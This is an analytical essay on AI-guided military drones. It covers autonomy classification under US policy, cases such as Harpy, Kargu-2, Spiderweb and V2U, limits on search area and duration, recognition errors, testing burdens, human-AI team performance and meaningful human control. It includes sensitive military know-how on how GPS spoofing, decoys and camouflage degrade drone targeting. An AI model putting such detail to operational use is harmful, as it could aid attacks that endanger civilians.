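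Soldiers' opinions are mixed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. Technicians told The New York Times that drones with AI targeting tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both criticisms could be true even if AI targeting sharply raises the average hit rate, because most pilots are not highly skilled and many work under jamming.

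Use has grown quickly since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI terminal guidance spread to short-range FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones, which can fly over 200 km, in the three months before September 2026, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The scale of use shows that Ukrainian forces find the technology worth buying, but the source gave no hit rate.

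A hit rate would also not distinguish a drone that hits the wrong van, the error that matters most to civilians, from one that crashes in an empty field, because both count as failures. None of these sources contains an estimate of how often drones hit the wrong target.

### When has a person chosen the target?

Under the US definition, a weapon that loses its link can still be semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target or the "specific target group". This is usually easy to determine after a lock-on. If the pilot picked out a truck and the software followed it, the pilot's selection holds unless the software switches to a different truck.

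Human control is much harder to maintain if the weapon has to find the target again. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have since scattered. If each tank can drive across country at 20 km/h, it could be anywhere within 1.4 square kilometres after two minutes and anywhere within 140 square kilometres after 20 minutes, because the area grows with the square of the time.

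If there is one other enemy tank for every 14 square kilometres, a search after two minutes would be unlikely to find any tank except the original ten. A search of the whole area after 20 minutes would also find about ten others, so about half the tanks the drones could attack would not be from the formation the operator selected.

If a surveillance drone followed each tank during those 20 minutes as the formation broke up, and passed on its position, an unbroken record connects each tank with the group the operator chose. The attack could then reasonably count as semi-autonomous. If nobody was watching, the attacking drones can only look for things that resemble tanks, so in practice the operator has chosen a type of target and an area rather than a particular formation. That probably makes the attack autonomous in the US sense, although, as Just Security notes, the directive doesn't specify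 how tightly bounded a target group must be. Restricting the search area reduces the number of other tanks in it, but the software still has no way to distinguish them from the tanks in the formation.

The other ten are enemy tanks too, so for military purposes it may hardly matter which ones the drones hit. But when the operator approved the attack, the tanks were together in a field, and the operator could judge the danger to civilians there. If one of them is now parked against a farmhouse, nobody has judged the danger there, even if the drone finds exactly the right tank.

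### Harpy, Kargu-2, Spiderweb and V2U

The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars by their signals and dives on them. No person picks the individual radar, so the Harpy counts as autonomous, though Just Security says only that it arguably does. It has caused less alarm than newer weapons, probably because few civilian objects transmit signals like a military radar's, but a radar's signal does not indicate whether there is a hospital next to it.

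What the Turkish Kargu-2 did in Libya is disputed. The United Nations (2021) panel of experts on Libya reported that after an offensive in 2020, drones had "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It listed the Kargu-2 among lethal autonomous weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

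The Kargu-2 may have been the first drone to choose human targets in combat, but this evidence does not establish it. The panel attributes the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, without saying which hit which convoy. A drone that an operator has already locked on to a truck can also attack without connectivity. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for its own targets, but the passage describes how the weapons were programmed and does not document a strike in which one did so. STM has an obvious interest in denying that the drone chose its own targets.

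Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is better documented. The Security Service of Ukraine says in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that its FPV drones hit 41 aircraft at four bases and combined AI with manual control. When some drones lost their signal, they switched to AI to follow a pre-planned route. Janes judged that operators probably steered by hand once the drones reached the airfields. According to reports cited in Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), the planners had trained the software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that it would hit weak spots.

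Most of this looks semi-autonomous. A row of parked bombers at a named base is about as specific as a target group can be, and bombers can't scatter in the time a small drone takes to cross an airfield. A drone that lost its signal before its operator had picked an aircraft is harder to classify. If it flew to one parking space, the planners had chosen that space, though perhaps not the aircraft standing on it that day. If it chose among several aircraft, the classification depends on whether the planners had limited it to that group.

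Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a weapon that selects its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone can use AI to search for and select targets. Early versions had a mobile-network modem that allowed manual control. CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, while those recovered in October and November had no external communication system. Nobody could have approved or stopped an attack by one of the later drones after launch. A drone without a modem could simply fly to fixed coordinates, so the missing modem does not prove that the V2U chooses its targets. But the V2U also carries a powerful AI computer and, reportedly, object-recognition software, and CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

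The best-known V2U attack is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it first appears. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov's account of seven V2Us over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. They apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle, and dived. The article suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets, or that the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. However, the drones probably still had modems at the time, so a person may have chosen the market.

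The Hornet may raise the same question at a larger scale. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day in spring 2025, while 10,000 Hornets in three months is about 110 a day. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that a Hornet can select its own target once it is over enemy territory. If he is right, a strike in which it does so would be autonomous in the US sense. But the public reports don't state how often the drone selected the target and how often a pilot did.

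### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene later, a commander can still restrict what the weapon may do. Five kinds of limit are common in proposals and designs, and each leaves some errors untouched:

| Limit | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attacks on anything the software labels as another type | An attack on a civilian lorry that the software labels as military |
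| Area | Attacks outside the boundary, if the drone knows its position | An attack on a civilian vehicle that drives in |
| Duration | Attacks long after the commander's information has gone out of date | Errors caused by changes within the time allowed |
| Number of attacks | The same fault causing one wrong attack after another | The first wrong attack |
| Self-destruction or return | An armed drone lying in a field for somebody to find | Harm where it explodes, or a crash on the way home |

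Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a square four kilometres on a side for 40 minutes and attack any tank. In that time, 24 civilian vehicles come into the drone's view, and the software has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for a tank. The chance that it mistakes at least one is 71%. If traffic is steady, cutting the search to ten minutes reduces the number of vehicles to six and the chance to 26%. If a smaller square then halves the number to three, the chance falls to 14%. The software's error rate for each vehicle stays the same, but the risk falls because fewer civilian vehicles come into view.

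The calculation works only if the commander has predicted the traffic correctly. If the village starts to evacuate ten minutes after launch, a hundred vehicles may cross the square, and the chance of a mistake is then over 99%. The limits on area and duration still apply, but they were based on a forecast that is now wrong. An operator with a working link could see the vehicles and call the drone back.

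A limit on the number of attacks matters for a reusable bomber or a swarm, but matters little for a single drone that destroys itself in its first attack. In a swarm, 60 drones with the same software could all mistake the same kind of bus for a troop carrier. The commander could cap the group at three attacks and check the results before allowing more, but the drones would have to share a count, which is difficult if they can't communicate.

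An area limit is also only as reliable as the drone's navigation. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit called ZIR, whose users can upload a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone. Satellite positioning is often unavailable near the front, and an enemy can fake the signal. If a fake signal shifts the drone's calculated position by two kilometres, the area where it may attack shifts by the same distance, perhaps onto the next village. Many drones therefore compare roads, rivers and other features below them with stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). ZIR's developers tested a similar method with encouraging results, but only on a test range, in a flight of about five kilometres that returned to its starting point.

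A sixth instruction, what the drone should do when its link drops, may matter as much as these five. A commander could let it continue only if the pilot had already locked on to a target, and otherwise make it return or crash somewhere harmless. Under this rule, the Bumblebee at Borysivka would still have hit the warehouse, but a drone that lost contact on the way there would have been wasted. The rule keeps a person in the loop even under heavy jamming, and its main drawback is the lost drones. For a drone hunting lorries 150 km behind the front, beyond reach of an ordinary radio link, the rule might make nearly every mission fail unless the army pays for satellite links or relays.

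Without a link, an autonomous weapon can't get input from its operator, so if it can't stay within its limits, it can comply with the US directive only by ending the engagement.

### What a small drone can recognise

An aircraft the size of a model plane can carry only a small camera and a small computer. One Ukrainian guidance module costs about $50 to $100, including the camera, computer board and software. According to CSIS, recognition ranges in combat have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and to two kilometres in the best conditions.

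A drone may recognise a target at long range even when its camera image shows little detail. With an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 60-degree field of view and no zoom, a seven-metre tank one kilometre away is about 12 pixels long, and a person is less than one pixel wide. At 100 metres the person is about eight pixels wide, which might be enough to show raised arms, but a drone flying at 72 km/h is then five seconds from impact.

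Higher image resolution would not solve the problem of recognising surrender. International law forbids attacking people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and recognising them takes more than recognising a soldier. The categories that ZIR's developers list include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, but not a wounded soldier or one who has given up. A man lying in a ditch may be injured, hiding or aiming a rifle. Even a person watching good video can get this wrong, but a person can wait or look from another side, which a small drone on its final dive usually can't do.

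Unfamiliar conditions also cause ordinary errors. Fog, snow and darkness degrade camera images, and dense towns confuse both software and trained operators. Crews in Ukraine cover their vehicles with nets and weld cages over the turrets, so a model trained on photographs of unmodified tanks may fail to recognise a caged one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator to identify targets, or somebody to retrain the model for new or complex surroundings. The Hornet's record since then suggests that software can now identify vehicles, at least on supply roads, well enough for large-scale use.

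The evidence on decoys is thin. CSIS says in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but later says that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse both recognition software and human operators. These claims could both be true of different decoys or different months, since each side keeps changing its tricks and retraining its models, but the study gives no detection rates. A drone that attacks a decoy is wasted, and if the enemy has put the decoy beside an inhabited house, the strike can also kill the residents.

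The software's confidence score is a poor safeguard against these errors because it reflects how closely an image resembles examples from training. A model trained on tanks, trucks and cars but not combine harvesters may give a harvester a high score as a tank. With a working link, the software can refer doubtful cases to a person. When the link drops, the software must either attack those targets or pass them over. Passing them over is safer for civilians but lets more tanks escape, and a commander who is short of drones will be tempted to lower the score needed for an attack.

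### Why testing cannot cover the battlefield

If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the software mistakes fewer than one in a hundred civilian vehicles for targets therefore takes 300 trials without an error. Showing this separately for every combination of ten kinds of vehicle, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four landscapes takes 180,000.

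Testers can cheaply run most of those trials on recorded images, but only on images that somebody has already collected. The enemy may put a new kind of net over its trucks the following week. The test results would still hold for trucks without the new net, but testers would have to guess how far they apply to trucks under it until somebody collects new images.

Retraining on those pictures creates a different model. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version, and that even small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to work out. An army may have to choose between an old model it has tested and a new one that suits the current battlefield. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review starts during development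 rather than at the end. This should reveal some problems earlier, but it would not shorten the trials.

The amount of testing needed also depends on what the person has already decided. If a pilot has marked the target, testers mainly have to show that the software keeps following the same object through smoke, past other vehicles and behind trees. If the software has to find the target, they must also show that it rejects everything else that might turn up in the search area, including objects nobody thought to photograph for training or testing.

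## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

When the link to a drone holds, an officer and the drone's software can work on the same target together. The hope is for complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either would alone. In experiments, people with AI help usually do better than people without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Some exceptions resemble military tasks.

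### Centaurs in chess

Much of the enthusiasm for pairing people with machines comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers the result was 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. People later called a human and a computer playing together a centaur.

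In 2005, an online tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* quotes Kasparov's explanation, which was that the amateurs were unusually good at "manipulating and coaching their computers". In the same year Arno Nickel, a leading correspondence player with an ordinary PC, beat the chess supercomputer Hydra by two wins and a draw, according to a post in the forum thread *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?*

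Scharre brought the idea into the debate about weapons in 2016, under the name "centaur warfighting". He argued that a combined system could have the precision of automation and the flexibility of a human mind, so there was no need to choose between people and machines. He accepted that this doesn't work when events move too fast for a person or when the radio link fails.

In chess, the advantage of pairing a person with a program has since shrunk. Correspondence players may use chess programs freely and can think about a move for days. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, wrote in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that the long-term manoeuvres in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". But 119 of the 136 games in that championship were draws, according to a news article quoted on Slashdot. Players counted 126 draws and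 no wins in the next championship.

Those draws don't prove that the humans contributed nothing, because every player had a program. Finding out would take matches between centaurs and programs playing alone. But when almost nobody can win, a person can add little, and whatever people do add takes a lot of time, according to a comment in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a general condition that fits this history. A person and an AI can together outperform either alone only if, as AI improves, it becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair does better. Chess programs seem to have crossed most of that range in about two decades. AI may take longer to cross it in war, because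 in chess the whole board is visible and the rules never change, while in war an enemy can hide tanks or invent a new decoy.

### Rescued cases and spoiled cases

Suppose the brigade's software labels 90 of 100 objects correctly, and the officer would be right about six of the other ten. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 96 right, but the officer has to guess when to overrule the software. If the officer's overrides correct four errors and introduce eight new ones, the team gets 86 right, four fewer than the software would have gotten alone.

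In general,

*team's score = machine's score + cases rescued − cases spoiled*

The team therefore beats the machine only if the person rescues more cases than they spoil. For complementarity it must also beat the person working alone. If $a$ is the machine's accuracy, $r$ is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and $s$ is the share of its right answers that the person spoils, the team beats the machine when

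$$s < \frac{r(1-a)}{a}$$

The officer corrects 40% of the software's errors, so the check improves overall accuracy only if the officer wrongly changes fewer than 4.4% of its right answers. The actual figure is 8.9%. If the software improves to 99% accuracy and the officer still corrects 40% of its errors, the limit falls to 0.4%. As with the alert reviewer, a useful check can become harmful as the software improves, at least if all mistakes count equally.

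*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured how much could be gained by combining human and AI answers. On its questions, an AI model scored 65.3% and committees of three people scored 62.5%, but choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Committees working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, but this fell to 20.6% when the raters could see the AI's three best answers. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also agreed with more of the AI's right answers. Help of this kind makes people's errors more like the machine's, which leaves less to gain from combining their answers.

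Prompting models to make different errors from people doesn't seem to work well either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that on real-world forecasting questions, current models did not naturally make the pattern of errors that a human-machine pair needs, and that such prompts had little effect.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

Researchers call it deferral when software refers only the doubtful cases to a person, as in the scheme with two confidence thresholds.

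Suppose the software, which alone gets 90 of 100 cases right, refers the 20 it is least confident about to the officer, who gets 15 of them right. If the confidence scores are informative, those 20 might include eight of the software's ten errors. The software then gets 78 of the other 80 right, and the team scores 93. If the scores are uninformative, the 20 include only two errors, the software gets 72 of the other 80 right, and the team scores 87. The officer's workload and accuracy are the same in both cases, but the team outscores the software alone only in the first.

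Confidence scores have to separate right answers from wrong ones, and being accurate on average doesn't guarantee that. Software that reports 90% confidence in every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which cases to refer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, one model's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even with the best referral rule for each, the teams averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI working alone.

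*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with GPT-5-mini. The model scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% with the best rule for referring questions to people, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This was partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and partly because the confidence scores could not identify those questions. On the deception-detection task, the scores were no better than a coin flip.

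The people also did worse than the model on the questions where its confidence was lowest, scoring 28.4% to its 37.7%. Low confidence is therefore a reason to refer a case to a person only if the person is better at that kind of case. The raters were members of the public. An officer who has studied tanks for ten years should do better, but that experience may not help much if the thermal image is blurred.

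An army might do better to refer cases to officers by type. Xu and colleagues found that in one set of questions people were good at spotting warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. If past cases show that officers judge vehicles near houses better than the software does, the software could refer all such vehicles to them, whatever its confidence.

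### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main summary of this research. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

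When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved making something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks that involved choosing between options, though the gain over the better performer on the first kind was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

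In the 2024 Pentagon figures, human analysts identified objects better than Maven did, so a team of the two would be among the cases where combining people and machines tended to help. If newer software has overtaken the analysts, the team would be among those where it tended not to. The experiments did not involve targeting, and comparing different studies can't prove what causes the gains, but armies should at least find out whether the analysts or the software perform better before deciding how to combine them.

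Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer studies, almost none of which were in the earlier summary. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

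They also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That favours pairing in the narrow sense over having a person approve or refuse a finished answer. But only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 summary had divided the work in advance.

Practice with feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 summary and found that most did not let participants learn from their results. Explanations from the AI were associated with better team performance when people also learned whether they had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. An officer doesn't get this feedback if nobody investigates their strikes afterwards.

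Medicine offers some of the best tests with language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system built for collaboration, which compared its own diagnosis with theirs and pointed out the disagreements. They gained much more from it, though they still didn't beat it:

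| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis in *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Mixed questions in Xu and colleagues | 50% | 69% | 69% |

The top two rows come from one research team. Both used the same kind of participants, the same interface and equally accurate AI, but the people's skill differed.

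Some studies do find that people and machines perform better together than either does alone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and models making systematically different errors. Pooling also avoids relying on one person to know when to overrule the machine. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models make fewer errors for people to correct.

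### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested human-machine teams in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, six companies and a military team spend two weeks near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, building software for one part of an air battle manager's job. For DASH 2, in July 2025, that part was matching a weapon to a target. The developers watched crews work without help, built their tools, and revised them after 45-minute simulations. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews without the software to crews with it. Published results from the main trials look like this:

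| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Software under 10 seconds, people about 16 minutes | Software's error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce plans of action | Software under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, 48% of people's |
| Follow-on trial, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan with three linked tools | One crew completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one | Analysis unfinished at the time of the report |

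Software was much faster than people in the Air Force's DASH 2 wargame, but two officers gave different figures for the gap. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference, and that it produced ten options to the crews' three. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, told DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many options. They were presumably measuring different things.

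More options aren't always better, either. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At five seconds each, reading all the solutions to one problem would take 25 minutes, longer than the crews took to come up with their own. The tools ranked the solutions, so a battle manager would probably read only the top few. Some solutions were also bad. Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the target was under cloud. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90%.

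The most striking result, the 97% in DASH 3, compares the software with people and comes from the best tool in the trial, though *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) presents it as evidence for teaming. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose an unfamiliar scenario and put the crews under stress. The winning company had first converted all the briefing documents into a form its software could handle. Producing plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that people can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

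The Air Force scored the plans itself, and its research laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the crews' performance and workload in DASH 2. This is better than leaving the evaluation to the companies, but the Air Force is also testing products it hopes to buy. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial in 2026 but gives no error rates.

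None of these accounts gives a quality score for people alone, the software alone and the two together, so they don't show whether the teams did better than either alone. If the best tool really produces 97 valid plans in 100, a crew can fix at most three, and it makes the results worse if it spoils more plans than it fixes. People who struggled to write valid plans might still be good at spotting invalid ones, since checking is often easier than writing. The Air Force could test whether crews improve the software's plans by scoring the same plans before and after the crews change them.

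The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also mean something different in the trials than they do for weapons. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has ranked the recommendations. In weapons terminology, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens until they decide.

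### Dogfights and drone escorts

In 2020, the program that won DARPA's contest of simulated dogfights beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. DARPA then put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming as close as 600 metres. Safety pilots on board could take over at any moment. DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

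These flights tested whether software could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without breaking safety rules. The people in the X-62A were there as fail-safes, so the flights provide little evidence about how well people and software work together. DARPA's longer-term idea was for the software to fly the manoeuvres while the pilot manages the wider battle. That depends on the pilot leaving the software switched on. In an earlier DARPA test reported by The War Zone, one pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

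In *‘Let the AI do it’*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, who rode in the X-62A as Air Force secretary in 2024, has since said that people should let AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. That would make sense if accuracy were all that mattered and the person introduced more errors than they corrected. But the dogfights tested flying and the DASH trials tested planning, so neither showed whether software can judge who may lawfully be killed.

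The division of work is clearer with drones that escort crewed fighters. The pilot assigns a task, such as patrolling an area, and the drone flies itself. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone over Nevada. That December, over Australia, an MQ-28 drone used tracking data from a crewed F/A-18F to destroy a target drone with a missile. An operator aboard an E-7A radar plane authorised the shot.

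These tests showed that the links, the shared data and the missile worked. They did not measure whether a fighter with escorts wins more often than two fighters, or than drones directed from the ground. A person kept the authority to fire, though in Australia that person wasn't in the fighter. Placing that person elsewhere may be sensible, since fighter pilots have their own aircraft to fly, and fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, depends on how much attention the operator can spare.

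### Teammate or tool?

A Canadian officer who took part in DASH 3 spoke of needing "the help of machine teammates". Some researchers take the phrase literally. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes people and AI as distinct team members that learn from each other and adjust their behaviour to match. In its model, the AI is given more authority as the person's trust and the pair's shared understanding of the situation grow, and less when conditions become uncertain.

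Maathuis and Cools tried the model on an imaginary cyberattack against air defences in a coastal city. For half an hour the simulated partners learned and the AI gained authority. Then uncertainty about harm to civilians made trust collapse, and the AI abruptly lost its authority. No real officers took part, and the results follow from the equations and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose. They also cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which joint learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

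Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that human-machine teams are new actors in war because their decisions come from two different kinds of thinking. He expects the machine's contribution to favour whatever can be counted, such as destroyed vehicles, over harder judgements about an enemy's will to fight, which could push armies towards slow wars of attrition. He suggests that this may have happened in Ukraine in 2023, but concedes that it can't be proved. His worry is reasonable, but a mere tool could have the same effect, since a commander whose screen counts only destroyed tanks may end up fighting to destroy tanks.

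The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools that people control. He says that thinking of computers as teammates leads to worse designs and makes it less clear who is responsible. Others compare military machines to trained animals, which act on their own but under a handler.

Research on human teams offers a way to compare these views. In 2004, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out what a machine would need to be a "team player". Team members must accept a common goal, even when it conflicts with their own, and they must be able to predict one another's actions and redirect one another as the situation changes.

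The brigade's drone meets these requirements only partly. It has a goal insofar as its software follows the object the operator has marked. But if a ceasefire begins while the drone is out of contact, the operator's goal changes while the drone keeps following the object. The drone is predictable when it follows a truck along an open road, but less predictable after an update or when the enemy tries a new kind of camouflage. The operator can redirect the drone as long as the link lasts. It is rarer for a drone to redirect its operator, though one whose software requests a view from another side before accepting a label does this to a small extent.

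By that standard, today's systems are tools with a few of a teammate's abilities. Engineers can add more of those abilities without anyone calling the systems teammates. The errors of Skitka's students who left responsibility to the aid are a reason to be careful with the word, since an officer who thinks of the software as a colleague may be quicker to assume that it has checked for the farmhouse.

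## When is human control meaningful, and who answers for mistakes?

If the brigade attacks a farmhouse by mistake, a court could try the officer who approved the attack, but not the software. Trying the officer is fair only if he or she had real control over the attack. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and soldiers have argued about how much control is enough, mostly using the term "meaningful human control". Closeness to the trigger is a poor measure of control, because an officer who approves an attack in seconds may have less of it than a commander who set the attack's limits hours earlier.

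### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013, a British minister told parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group, argued that the minister's promise needed a definition. Somebody sets the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, and the group considered that alone "clearly not sufficient". It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

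- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested this target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- Action: a person has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

One attack can cover several objects, so a single approval to attack three tanks could count as meaningful human control. That approval would not be enough if the weapon went on to make further attacks, each needing a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

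The phrase spread quickly and lost some of its meaning. Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that many people had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Without them, a government could claim to control a weapon because it had tested the design thoroughly, even if nobody thought about any particular attack.

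### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a philosophical definition with two conditions, neither of which requires a person in the loop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition for meaningful human control tracking. The whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One way to test this is to consider whether an attack on tanks would stop if children were playing beside them. A good record doesn't show that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

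The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, programs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know the drone's weaknesses but think its use is the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the drone. Then none of them meets the condition, even if they all act in good faith.

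Suppose an officer has ten seconds to approve an attack on a warm blur that the software has labelled as a tank. A tractor would look much the same, and the officer would probably still approve, so the officer's wish to spare farmers has almost no influence on what happens. If the officer also joined the unit last week and has never seen the software fail, the attack can't be traced to the officer's understanding either.

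In another case, a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks along a valley road and won't be able to intervene. The commander has trained with the drone, knows roughly how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks, and has studied the morning's traffic. If traffic is steady, cutting the search from 40 minutes to ten removes three quarters of the expected mistakes, whereas the credulous reviewer, who looked at every nomination, stopped only a fifth of the wrong ones. The shorter search will also find fewer tanks.

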